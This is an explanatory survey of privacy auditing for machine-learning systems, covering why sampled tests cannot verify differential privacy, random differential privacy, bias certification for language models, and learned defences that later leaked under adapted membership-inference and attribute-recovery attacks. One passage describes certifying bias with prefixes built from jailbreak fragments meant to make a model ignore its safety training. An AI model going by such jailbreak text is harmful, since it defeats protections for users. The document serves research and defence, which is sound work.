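- A program takes a yes-or-no answer from each person and publishes only whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other answers can work out the last one. But the auditor has set every answer by a coin flip and knows none of them, so the guesses are no better than chance.

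Repeated runs on a single pair don't have this ceiling. Keinan and colleagues show that every algorithm has some pair on which the lower limit approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows. Many runs would expose the odd-or-even program, because everything except one answer stays fixed.

The third example matters most for DP-SGD, which adds the gradients of many records together, so canaries obscure one another. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes canaries designed to disturb one another less. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower limits close to the true values for various private algorithms, including some with a positive δ. This is compatible with the limits on one-run audits that Keinan and colleagues proved, since these audits can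 work well for an algorithm that often shows its worst leakage and does so separately for each record.

Sometimes an auditor can't do even one new training run because the model is already public. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) instead compares known training records with records that the developer didn't use. The paper likens this method to an observational study and earlier audits to randomised trials. If the training records are older than the others, for instance, an attack may identify them by their age even if the model has memorised nothing. The auditor has to correct for such differences, and the result is unreliable if the correction is poor.

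### What audits are good for

Audits are most useful for refuting a claim of differential privacy, because the guarantee covers every pair and one counterexample disproves it. D'Silva and colleagues audited the published code of PrivDPR, a method for releasing network data that was meant to protect each person in the network. They tested a trivial edge case first, then more realistic networks, including real ones. Every pair they tested gave a lower limit on ε that was above the claimed value. They also note that ordinary attacks, such as trying to re-identify people in the published network, can miss such violations.

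Audits also find programming errors, as tests of open-source privacy libraries have shown. In the method described in a NIST article, the tester runs the program on both neighbouring inputs, looks for outputs that are too frequent or too rare for the claimed ε, and then has to rule out chance. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, which NIST finalised in 2025, describes "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. In slides about the guidelines, Near and colleagues warn that implementation bugs are easy to introduce and hard to detect, and recommend well-tested libraries. Such testing checks whether the code matches the proof, but a clean test cannot replace the proof.

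With a proof and an audit together, a developer knows that the true ε lies between two numbers. For the classifier that Steinke and colleagues audited, those numbers were 1.8 and 4. A model trained with a penalty usually has no proven upper bound, so if an audit gives ε ≥ 0.3, the true ε could be anything from 0.3 to infinity.

Developers can still use audits to compare versions of a system if they test each version on the same pairs with the same number of runs. The attacks must also be equally strong, which is harder to arrange. Haney and colleagues found that no single attack worked best against every data generator. At least one attack succeeded on every combination of dataset and generator they tried, although standard software often rated the generator as safe. They warn that a low score may mean either that the system is private or that the measurement was poor. A developer who finds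 that a new penalty halves the measured leakage should therefore try attacks designed for the new model before concluding that it leaks less.

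## From tested pairs to all pairs

An audit tests one neighbouring pair, but customers want to know about pairs that nobody tested. A developer can learn about these by testing pairs drawn at random. If a share p of all pairs would fail the test, n randomly drawn pairs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who tests n random pairs and sees no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3/n of all pairs would fail.

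| Random pairs tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failing share | The same share of ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 230,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

He and colleagues tested their shopping agent on 128 tasks. They reported an average advantage rather than whether each pair passed or failed. Even 128 passes could not have ruled out 230,000 exposed users in ten million, or 2.3%. A single failure would raise that limit to 3.7%.

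The limit applies only to the population that supplied the test pairs. TWAIN's twins are not supposed to differ only in a number, so a clean test on 3,000 of them would be no evidence about two customers with debts of different sizes. If the total variation distance between the test population and the real one is 0.05, the limit on the failing share rises from 0.1% to 5.1% for real customers. Gilbert and McMillan found that a tester using random pairs has to know the population about as precisely as the failing share it wants to confirm. The limit also doesn't cover a merchant who picks its questions to expose customers, because those questions aren't drawn at random.

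The rule also assumes that the developer can tell whether a pair passes. This is easy for a deterministic classifier, because the developer can compare its two scores directly. For an agent that samples its words, a difference between two messages proves little. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests on paired prompts tacitly attribute any difference in the answers to the changed attribute, although language models also react to harmless rewording. It proposes using paraphrases as a baseline, which helps to identify the cause of a difference. But a pair passes a privacy test only if the two output distributions are close, and a developer has to infer that from a limited number of runs.

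Tests that miss failures weaken the limit on the share of failing pairs. If a test catches a failing pair with probability d, clean results on n pairs limit that share to about 3/(n·d). If an agent reveals everything in one session out of 10,000, an audit that runs 1,000 sessions on each member of a pair catches the leak with a probability of at most about 0.1. So 3,000 clean audits, which take six million sessions, limit the share of pairs with such a leak to about 1% at best. If the developer doesn't know how rare a leak might be, d is also unknown, and the developer can't calculate a limit.

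### Random differential privacy

Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2011), in *Random Differential Privacy*, turned a claim about most pairs into a formal definition. Draw n + 1 records independently from a population. The first n form the dataset D, and replacing the last of them with the spare record gives D′. A mechanism M is (ε, γ)-randomly differentially private if, with probability at least 1 − γ over this draw,

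Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] for every set S of outputs,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

Gamma (γ) allows for rare data, whereas δ allows for rare outputs. A patient whose record belongs to the γ share may have no protection in any run of the mechanism. Even with γ = 0, the guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy, because the inequality can still fail for records that have no chance of being drawn, such as one with an impossible value typed by mistake.

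The definition composes in the usual way, with the ε values and the γ values each adding up across releases. Twelve monthly releases with γ = 0.1% each have a combined γ of 1.2%.

Hall and colleagues used the definition to publish more accurate counts. Suppose a hospital sorts 10,000 patients by 50 diagnoses and publishes the number of patients with each. Their method adds Laplace noise to every count above zero but publishes the zeros unchanged. If only one woman has a certain diagnosis, the published count is 1 plus noise, which is practically never 0. If she were removed from the data, it would be 0. An observer can therefore tell the two datasets apart with certainty, so no finite ε satisfies differential privacy for this pair.

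The method still satisfies the definition with γ = 1%. At most 50 of the 10,001 patients can be the only one with their diagnosis, since each of the 50 diagnoses can have at most one such patient. The inequality fails only if one of the two swapped patients is such a patient, and the chance of that is at most 2 × 50/10,001, just under 1%.

In return, the total error grows with the number of diagnoses that actually occur instead of the number on the list. In a simulation with 500 data points and 25 cells, 23 of them empty, the counts were usually much more accurate than with ordinary differential privacy. Hall and colleagues call their definition a "radical weakening" and do not propose it as a replacement. They note that an attacker who knows all the other records would immediately learn about someone who is alone in a cell. In this example, the patients who lose protection are those with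 the rarest diagnoses, who are also the easiest to identify. Hall and colleagues also set the amount of noise from sampled pairs, with a similar loss of protection.

### Certifying bias in language models

Fairness research offers an example of an honest claim about random pairs. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how often a language model gives biased answers to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), calls it futile to check that a model is fair on all inputs, because people send such varied prompts that a few will always produce a biased answer. Existing methods that prove a property for every input need access to the model's internals and do not scale to large language models.

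Their method, LLMCert-B, instead bounds the probability that a model's answers to a randomly drawn set of prompts are unbiased. The developer specifies a distribution over sets of prompts, draws sets from it at random, collects the model's answers and judges whether each set of answers is biased. The certificate gives a lower and an upper limit on that probability at a stated confidence. For instance, if 47 of 50 sets were judged unbiased, the Clopper–Pearson limits at 95% confidence would be 83.5% and 98.7%.

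A certificate depends heavily on which distribution the developer specifies. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three kinds of random prefix before each prompt. The first was a random sequence of tokens. The second mixed pieces of known jailbreaks, which are texts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. The third was a jailbreak with slight changes to the numbers the model uses to represent it. These prefixes take little computation to generate, and the certificates exposed weaknesses in leading models.

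A developer of a shopping agent could copy this format. The developer might claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.9% of pairs pass a specified test when customers are drawn from a published generator and the store assistant's questions are drawn from a published list. Others could check this claim and object to the generator or the list. But it would be a certificate only in Chaudhary and colleagues' sense, a bound on how often the system fails. It would not limit how much the agent leaks about customers in the remaining 0.1% of pairs.

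### Why samples cannot verify pure differential privacy

An auditor who can only feed inputs to a system and look at the outputs cannot get from "most pairs" to "all pairs" without knowing something else about the system, even with more computing power and a better test. Three groups of researchers have proved this, and some of the proofs need only a single pair.

Gilbert and McMillan proved that no tester can verify, in a finite number of runs, that a system satisfies pure differential privacy (a given ε with δ = 0). Such a tester would have to accept a private system, and reject one whose true ε exceeds the claim by more than some fixed margin, each with probability at least two-thirds.

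The proof compares two systems that look the same in practice. The table shows the probability that each of two imaginary agents of this kind mentions a debt in a session.

| Agent | Customer in debt | Neighbour without a debt | True ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.7 |
| B | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion | 21.4 |

An auditor who runs a million sessions for each customer has a 99.7% chance of never seeing the debt mentioned with either agent. The auditor must therefore give both agents nearly the same verdict, although a claim of ε = 1 is true for A and badly wrong for B. Running more sessions does not solve the problem, because for any number of sessions there are two agents that differ too rarely for the auditor to reliably tell them apart.

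Allowing a positive δ makes these rare events harmless, so a finite test exists, but it can require a very large number of runs. Gilbert and McMillan proved that the number of runs on each input must be at least on the order of 1/α², where α is the error in δ that the tester can tolerate. For an error of 0.00001, that means about ten billion runs. This many are needed because the excess may be part of a common event. If an agent says "Hello" in half of its sessions, chance variation easily hides a shift of 0.00001 in that rate.

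The number of runs must also grow almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A message of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^235 possible versions. An agent could draw its messages for customers in debt from one enormous set of harmless phrasings, and its messages for everyone else from another. A merchant who knew the two sets could always tell the customers apart. An auditor who didn't know them, and never saw the same message twice, could not tell from the samples alone that there were two sets. Real agents don't hide information this thoroughly, but the auditor would need something other than the samples to justify assuming that.

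### What is cheap to verify is cheap to break

Gilbert and McMillan also proved a more general result, which holds even if the tester has a full description of the system. Suppose someone invents a test that needs only r runs on each input. Take any system that the test is supposed to reject, and the neighbouring pair on which it leaks most. An attacker who knows how the system works, and who holds r outputs from an unknown member of this pair, can turn the test into an attack:

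1. Generate r outputs for the first member of the pair.
2. Give the test both batches, as if they came from the two members of a pair.
3. If the test accepts, answer that the unknown outputs came from the first member. If it rejects, answer that they came from the second.

If the unknown outputs came from the first member, both batches have the same distribution. That is perfectly private, so the test accepts at least two times in three. If they came from the second member, the batches come from the leaking pair, and the test rejects at least two times in three. The attacker is therefore right at least two times in three.

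So whenever r outputs are enough to verify a guarantee, r outputs are also enough to exploit any system that clearly violates it. When the guarantee is strong, even systems that violate it are hard to exploit, so the test needs many outputs. Suppose a system answers "yes" 50.5% of the time for one customer and 49.5% for the other, which gives ε = 0.02. An observer needs about 1,900 answers to identify the customer two times in three. Any test that reliably rejects this system when its developer claims ε = 0.01 therefore needs at least about 1,900 runs on each input. At a tenth of those ε values, the test needs a hundred times as many runs.

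### Estimating ε instead of testing a claim

An auditor also cannot guarantee an accurate estimate of ε by sampling until the estimate looks stable, even with no claim to accept or reject. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that for every estimator that eventually stops, and for any margin of error and any confidence level, there is a system on which the estimator misses the true ε by more than the margin too often to meet that level. The result holds even for a single pair with only two possible outputs, and even if the estimator has no limit on samples and can decide when to stop as it goes.

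The proof relies on the estimator having to stop eventually. Suppose that, when given only ordinary sessions, it usually stops within ten million of them. Its answer is then the same for every system that produces only ordinary sessions in that time. One can choose a leak so rare that it will almost certainly not appear before the estimator stops, and choose the leak's two probabilities so that their ratio makes ε as large as one likes.

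The same researchers show that knowing the output densities are smooth would help. Suppose the outputs are numbers in an interval of width W, and moving a distance t along the interval changes each density by at most C·t. If C is less than 2/W², each density is at least 1/W − CW/2 everywhere, so no region of the interval is too rare to sample. The estimator divides the interval into narrow bins, counts how many samples from each member of the pair fall into each bin, and reports the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. With enough samples, this is close to the true ε.

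A second smoothness assumption extends the result from one pair of secrets to all pairs. If the secret is also a number, and the density at each output changes only gradually as the secret changes, the estimator can divide the secrets into buckets and test every pair of bucket midpoints. The density at each output for any other secret cannot be very different from the density for its bucket's midpoint.

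Gorla and colleagues tried this on a version of the Laplace mechanism whose secrets and outputs both lie between 0 and 1, with a true ε of 1. They used 91 buckets, which give more than 8,000 ordered pairs, and about 1.9 million samples for each member of a pair. The estimator correctly returned 1, with a permitted error of 0.5. Among the results they list, only the pair of extreme secrets, 0 and 1, gave a value of 1, while secrets of 0.42 and 0.46 gave 0.06. An auditor who tested only pairs like the second would have greatly underestimated the leakage.

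In practice, about 400 times fewer samples were enough, but the theorem does not guarantee that. The theorem also stops applying when the mechanism adds less noise. At a true ε of 2, the density changes too steeply to meet the condition on C.

Gorla and colleagues point out that a provider could lie about the smoothness, C, as well as about ε. If the estimated ε contradicts the claimed one, the provider has misstated ε or C. If they agree, the provider may be honest, or may have given a false C to make them match. Gorla and colleagues propose checking whether the counts in adjacent bins differ more than the claimed C allows, but in their experiments this check missed false values of C that were close to the real one. A shopping agent poses a more basic problem, because its outputs are texts and clicks and nobody has a proven value of C for them.

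### A leak on one hidden input

Even if an auditor could learn the exact output distribution for any input, including the rare outputs, there would still be too many inputs to try. Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues proved in *Eureka* that no efficient estimator exists for ε and δ when the number of possible datasets is very large. An efficient estimator's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, whereas the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

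The proof again uses two programs. One publishes 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin, whatever the dataset, so it reveals nothing. The other does the same, except that it always publishes 1 for one secretly chosen dataset. This second program publishes 0 half the time on a neighbour of that dataset but never on the dataset itself, so its δ must be at least 0.5, however large ε is.

An auditor can tell the programs apart only by trying the special dataset. There are about 10^30 possible datasets of 100 yes-or-no entries, so a billion attempts would have less than a one in a billion trillion chance of finding the right one. A test on random pairs would correctly show that only a tiny share fail, but that doesn't protect the people in the one dataset that fails.

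Lu and colleagues respond with a weaker notion, *relative differential privacy*. The developer chooses a set T of datasets, and the inequality must hold between each dataset in T and every dataset formed by removing one of its records. A single dataset of 10,000 patients then has only 10,000 neighbours to check. Relative differential privacy keeps the useful properties of the original, including composition and post-processing. A developer can also enlarge T later, and the combined guarantee then has the largest ε and the largest δ of the separate guarantees.

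This approach suits a medical study with one fixed dataset better than a service whose data change every day. When a new patient arrives, the enlarged dataset is not in T, so the developer has to test it and all its neighbours.

To estimate δ for one pair, Lu and colleagues train a classifier to tell the outputs for the two datasets apart, after replacing a share of one dataset's outputs with blanks to account for e^ε. The error rate of the best possible classifier would give the exact δ. A classifier that makes more errors gives a δ that is too small, so the upper limit on δ depends on the classifier being nearly optimal. Their classifier is provably nearly optimal only with enough samples, and no fixed number is enough for every system.

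They report that estimating δ to within 0.00001 takes about 67 million samples and ten minutes for simple mechanisms. At that rate, checking 10,000 neighbours would take about ten weeks on one machine. Estimating values of δ below 0.0000001 would need more storage and parallel computing than a modern supercomputer offers. If the mechanism trains a model, each sample is a complete training run.

### Searching for the worst pair

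An auditor can search for the pair of datasets with the largest leak. *DP-Auditorium* (Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that does this in three ways. Random search generates pairs without using information about the system. Grid search works through a regular pattern of datasets, which helps when the auditor suspects a particular kind of bug. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which untested pairs will show large differences, and tries those next, along with some from regions where it has few results.

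This last method works well when leakage changes gradually. If an agent's messages become a little more revealing with every extra $1,000 of debt, a search that starts at $4,000 and $8,000 will soon reach much larger debts. Random testing might take thousands of pairs to get there. Since one bad pair refutes a claim of differential privacy, a good search can save a lot of work. The auditor should then confirm the violation on fresh runs.

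When a search finds nothing, the auditor learns much less. In the example with one hidden dataset, every other dataset looks perfectly private, so the results don't help the auditor find the hidden one. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the searched pairs because the auditor did not draw them at random. An auditor who wants both kinds of evidence needs a separate random sample to estimate the failing share.

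A search can also test the right pair of datasets and still miss the violation. Kong and colleagues ran four testing methods on a series of faulty programs, each with a pair of datasets on which it was known to violate its privacy claim. One program adds noise to a mean but uses the private number of records where it should use a noisy count. When the claimed ε was 0.01, some methods detected the violation in all ten attempts, but when it was 1.0, none of the four ever did, even with 500,000 samples. Another faulty program takes a stream of questions and reports which answers exceed a threshold. It is not differentially private for any finite ε, yet the three methods that could handle its output never detected a violation at either setting.

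### What restores a guarantee

Checking every pair in a finite set gives a guarantee, for example when a deterministic classifier scores only sentences from a fixed list. If the outputs are random, the developer has to compute their probabilities or prove a bound on them, because sampling leaves a chance of error for each pair and these chances add up over the list. For 95% overall confidence across 10,000 pairs, a simple Bonferroni correction requires 99.9995% confidence in each pair's upper limit.

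Sampling can still support an upper limit if no output is very rare. Gilbert and McMillan give a test of pure differential privacy for systems whose owner supplies the output probabilities for every input. The tester doesn't have to trust these probabilities, because they can be checked against the samples. But the number of runs grows with 1/β², where β is the probability of the rarest output. If that is one in a million, the test needs more than a trillion runs. It could work for a system that chooses among a few fixed replies, each reasonably common, but not for one that writes free text.

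With a proven smoothness bound, a developer can cover infinitely many pairs by checking finitely many. For example, a developer might prove that one extra dollar of debt never changes the log-probability of any output by more than 0.00001. Suppose the developer also proves ε ≤ 0.5 for all 820 pairs of debts that are multiples of $10,000 from $0 to $400,000. Every debt in that range is within $5,000 of such a multiple, which adds at most 0.05 for each member of a pair, so ε is at most 0.6 for any two debts in the range. The smoothness bound must come from a proof, not from tests, and it covers only changes in the amount of debt, not other facts such as a divorce or an illness.

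With access to a program's code, one can prove privacy for every input at once. Gorla and colleagues mention CheckDP, a tool that takes a program's source code and claimed privacy level and produces either a proof or a counterexample. Such tools do not always succeed. Lu and colleagues cite a report that another tool, LightDP, could not disprove the privacy of faulty versions of a program because the program's main loop had no fixed limit on repetitions.

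Proving something about a neural network's weights is much harder than proving it about a short program. DP-SGD avoids this difficulty because its proof holds for any weights.

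## Learned defences that passed their tests and then leaked

Many methods for protecting training records are supported by test results instead of a proof. Some use a training penalty, while others scramble the model's answers or train it on artificial data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five such defences on models that classify small images. In the usual test, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate found at most 7% of the training records. When they adapted the attack to each defence and aimed it at the kinds of record most at risk, it found between 28% and 74% of those records.

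### How an average hides the most exposed record

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd defence that they call "name and shame". Its only output is a 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and a 0 if it isn't. Everyone can see whether that person's record was used, while all the others have perfect protection. In a test on 50,000 records, half of them from the training data, an attacker could identify only one of the 25,000 members, a true-positive rate of 0.004%. A larger test would lower that rate without making the exposed person any safer.

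Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, on 20,000 classifiers without any defence, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The attacker first trains similar models, some with the target record and some without, and notes how confident each is in the record's label. The attacker then checks which group the model under attack resembles more in this respect.

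Over the whole collection, LiRA found 4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers had enough models to also calculate a true-positive rate for each picture, which is how often the attack recognised it in models that had trained on it. For the most exposed picture, this rate was 99.9%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% over the models that had not trained on it.

The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a ship on land. General rules about trucks don't help a model label a person "truck", so it has to memorise that picture. In the hospital's data, a patient with a rare condition or a wrongly entered diagnosis would be similarly exposed.

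Few developers can train 20,000 models for one test, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries designed to resemble the most exposed records. They trained 64 models for each defence, with each canary in the training data of half of them. On undefended models, using the 500 most exposed real pictures as canaries gave a combined true-positive rate of 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Using pictures with random wrong labels gave a rate close to the 99.9% for the single most exposed picture.

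### Four defences and the attacks that exposed them

The table shows how often attacks found members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues tuned the defences to reach at least 88% accuracy.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 89% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93% |
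| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88% |
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94% |

HAMP trains a classifier to be less confident. When someone submits a picture, it also replaces the classifier's confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA relies on these scores, so it detected little leakage. Aerni and colleagues used only the predicted label. They submitted 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each picture and recorded which ones the classifier got right. A simple statistical model could then predict from these results whether the original was in the training data. This nearly tripled the true-positive rate on ordinary pictures, and the rate reached 28.5% on mislabelled canaries.

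RelaxLoss is designed to prevent memorisation by keeping the training error from falling too low. Whenever the average error of a batch drops below a chosen level, the software adjusts the weights to raise it again. Because this rule controls only an average, the model can still memorise individual records. The standard attack found 74.1% of the mislabelled canaries without being adapted to this defence.

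In data-free distillation, a "teacher" model trains on the private pictures, and a generator then produces artificial pictures for the teacher to label. The developer releases only a "student" model, which learns from the artificial pictures and the teacher's labels. Some researchers had compared the artificial pictures with the private ones by eye and argued that the method protects privacy. It leaked the least of all the defences in the usual test, but the second most on mislabelled canaries. It is still unclear how the wrong labels reach a student that never sees the private pictures.

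Aerni and colleagues included self-supervised learning, though it isn't primarily a privacy defence, because the standard attack works poorly against it. An encoder first learns, without labels, to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture. A simple classifier then learns to assign labels from these descriptions. Mislabelled canaries are useless here because most of the memorising happens before the labels are used. The trained classifiers gave these canaries their false label only 1.3% of the time, far less often than random guessing would.

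The researchers instead planted pictures from ImageNet as canaries, which look unlike those in CIFAR-10, and measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for two altered versions of each picture. This attack found 40.6% of the canaries when the encoder was trained with SimCLR and 65.0% when it was trained with MoCo. These rates are for an attacker who has the encoder itself. Someone who could only query the finished classifier would find fewer.

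### SELENA and the limits of a partial proof

SELENA also uses teachers and a student, but it comes with a proof. The developer trains 25 teachers on overlapping parts of the private data. For each training record, the student learns from the predictions of only those teachers that did not train on it. The proof shows that these predictions reveal nothing about whether a record is in the data, as long as the attacker asks only about that record.

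Aerni and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. When they queried the teachers directly on a canary, using SELENA's rule for choosing teachers, the attack did no better than chance. But the student is trained on the teachers' predictions for all the records, and a record can influence predictions for other records that resemble it.

Suppose the data contain two nearly identical pictures of birds, one labelled "bird" and the other wrongly labelled "aeroplane". To label the first picture for the student, SELENA uses only teachers that did not train on it. Some of these teachers did train on the mislabelled picture, so they are likely to label the first one "aeroplane" too. The student learns this wrong label, and an attacker can then tell that the mislabelled picture was in the data.

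The attack found 13.8% of the mislabelled canaries when they had no planted duplicate, and 52.7% when the canary set also included a correctly labelled copy of each. The copy was present in only half of the models, which capped the attack's success rate at about 50%. The rate rose to 99.7% when every model's training data included a copy with the same wrong label.

SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". They found no pair in which both pictures had wrong labels, so the 99.7% describes a less realistic case. Near-duplicates may be common in hospital data, where a woman's six visits would produce six similar records. An odd diagnosis at one visit could then reach the student model through the other five records.

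The proof is correct, but it covers only one of the many predictions that shape the student. A differential privacy guarantee for a training method has to cover the finished model, including any effect one record has through other records.

### Removing an attribute from a model's internal numbers

Earlier defences for secrets in a model's input had failed in a similar way. They tried to remove an attribute, such as the race of a text's author, from the model's hidden states. Usually, an adversary network learns to predict the attribute from the hidden states while the encoder that produces them learns to make the adversary fail. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr's penalty, which is meant to protect training records, also trains a model against an adversary.

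In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested adversarial training on tweets. Their network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative while trying to hide the author's race, which an earlier project had estimated from location and wording. Half of the tweets came from each racial group, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Without the adversary, a classifier could predict race from the hidden states with 64.5% accuracy. After training with the adversary, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested that the hidden states no longer contained information about race.

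The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the training. The fresh attacker probably did better than the adversary because its target was fixed, while the adversary was trained against an encoder that kept changing to defeat it.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced a separately trained attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. None of the methods removed the attribute completely. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers never to rely on the training adversary's score and to check it with a separately trained attacker. For their shopping agent, He and colleagues made this check, but with a weak attacker.

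An attacker can also partly undo the removal. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, developed a method that works as follows:

1. Collect examples with known values of the attribute, and train an ordinary model to predict it.
2. Run the same examples through the protected encoder.
3. Train a small network to translate the encoder's numbers into those of the ordinary model.
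4. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from the translated numbers, and apply it to the target.

In one experiment, a network classified photos as indoor or outdoor scenes, and the attribute to hide was which of 365 kinds of scene each photo showed. Always guessing the same kind would be right 1.4% of the time. From unprotected numbers, the attack identified the kind 31.0% of the time. The adversary reduced this to 12.6%, but the translation step raised it to 19.7%. In a gender classifier for faces, the adversary reduced the accuracy of predicting race from 62.2% to 53.3%, and the translation step raised it to 59.4%. Always guessing the most common race would be right 42.5% of the time.

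The translation can't add information about the photo, so everything it uses was already in the protected numbers. Training with the adversary had put some of that information into a form the standard attack couldn't read. A different defence, which penalises an estimate of the statistical dependence between the numbers and the attribute, did better on the indoor-outdoor task. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time without translation and 3.1% with it. However, this defence usually reduced accuracy on the main task more, and on one dataset it left much more information about the attribute in the numbers.

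A developer also has to know in advance which attribute to remove, and needs training examples that differ in it. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. On faces of four races, an attacker could still predict race with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost as well as when the training data were mixed. An adversary can't learn to detect an attribute that never varies in its training data. Likewise, a shopping agent trained to hide debts and illnesses may still reveal a criminal record if no customer in its training data had one.

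The effect appeared again in biology when Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding other attributes of the samples. The adversary's error rose and stayed high, which suggested that the attributes were hidden, but logistic regression, a very simple classifier, could still recover a considerable amount about them. The leak mostly shrank as the penalty grew, so the training did help. Paul and colleagues point out that removing an attribute completely conflicts with accuracy if the attribute is related to the quantity the network has to predict.

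### Tuned against one attacker

Each of these defences worked against the attack its designers had in mind. HAMP hides confidence scores, SELENA's proof covers queries about the record itself, and the encoders had learned to defeat one particular network. But changing one visible sign of a secret gives attackers a reason to look for another, and other attacks then succeeded, or the same attack succeeded on different records.

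Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr called their 2018 penalty, adversarial regularization, a guarantee. By 2024 other researchers had circumvented it too, so Aerni and colleagues left it out of their tests.

Kaplan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Tale*, found another problem with tests of this penalty. To learn how a model treats records outside the training data, the developer needs a second set of records, and the model can leak those too. Most tests had measured leakage only from the training data. As a baseline, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on both sets, weighting each differently and using no adversary. For almost every balance between protecting the two sets, this baseline gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than adversarial regularization and a related penalty.

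*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (October 2026) measured how much an attack gains by adapting to a defence. Tokenizers split text into tokens for a language model, and their vocabulary can reveal what text they were built from. The paper scores attacks by how often they rank a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the most telling tokens from the vocabulary lowered a fixed attack's score to 0.548, but an attack that took the removal into account scored 0.694. Removing rare tokens worked better, but only after about 115,000 were removed, and the best attack still scored about 0.591.

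### The case for defences without a useful proof

People rely on unproven security every day. Aerni and colleagues point out that the standard cipher AES has no proof of security, although slower schemes exist whose security rests on a well-understood mathematical problem. Choosing speed or accuracy over proof would also be reasonable in machine learning if the defences withstood attacks as well. But AES is trusted because it has withstood decades of public attempts to break it, while most learned defences have faced only a few attacks, often chosen by their designers.

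In most of Aerni and colleagues' comparisons, the best defence was DP-SGD, which clips each record's influence and adds noise. They used so little noise that the proven ε was enormous, so this defence also had no useful guarantee.

| DP-SGD setting | Proven ε | Accuracy | Canaries found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | 3,558 | 88.3% | 2.7% |
| High accuracy | 180 million | 91.1% | 9.5% |
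| Very high accuracy | 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 63.2% |

DP-SGD's ε of 3,558 is too large to rule out any realistic attack. Yet at about 88% accuracy, HAMP, the least leaky of the five learned defences, still exposed ten times as many canaries as DP-SGD did. A plausible reason is that DP-SGD's clipping limits the influence of every record, including a mislabelled picture whose gradient would otherwise be very large. DP-SGD lost this advantage near 92% accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. All these results come from one image dataset, and Aerni and colleagues don't claim that DP-SGD is always the best choice.

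Without a useful ε, developers have to judge this protection by attacking it, as they would a learned defence. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a test on genetic data with ε = 200. At a false-positive rate of at most 1%, a version of LiRA found none of the 13 members, while another attack found four. At ε = 10, neither found any. Thirteen records are too few for precise rates, but a developer who had tried only LiRA would have thought ε = 200 safe. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) reports that several newer attacks did hardly better than chance once DP-SGD used enough noise for a meaningful guarantee, but that much noise greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

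Other researchers object that the attackers in these arguments are too strong. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023) write in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* that the attackers differential privacy guards against "are rarely encountered in practice". They consider a hospital that shares a model but never releases its data. In their analysis, the attacker doesn't know the record that may have been added, so they can notice that an output looks unlikely without it but can't compare that output with what the model would produce with it.

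Suppose a hospital publishes one number with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation equals the sensitivity. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker who knows a record can detect its presence in the data at most 9.2% of the time. The limit falls to 5.8% if the attacker doesn't know whether the record would push the number up or down. The 5.8% limit is proven, but it depends on what the attacker knows, so it no longer holds if the record leaks elsewhere. Kaissis and colleagues suggest reporting both figures.

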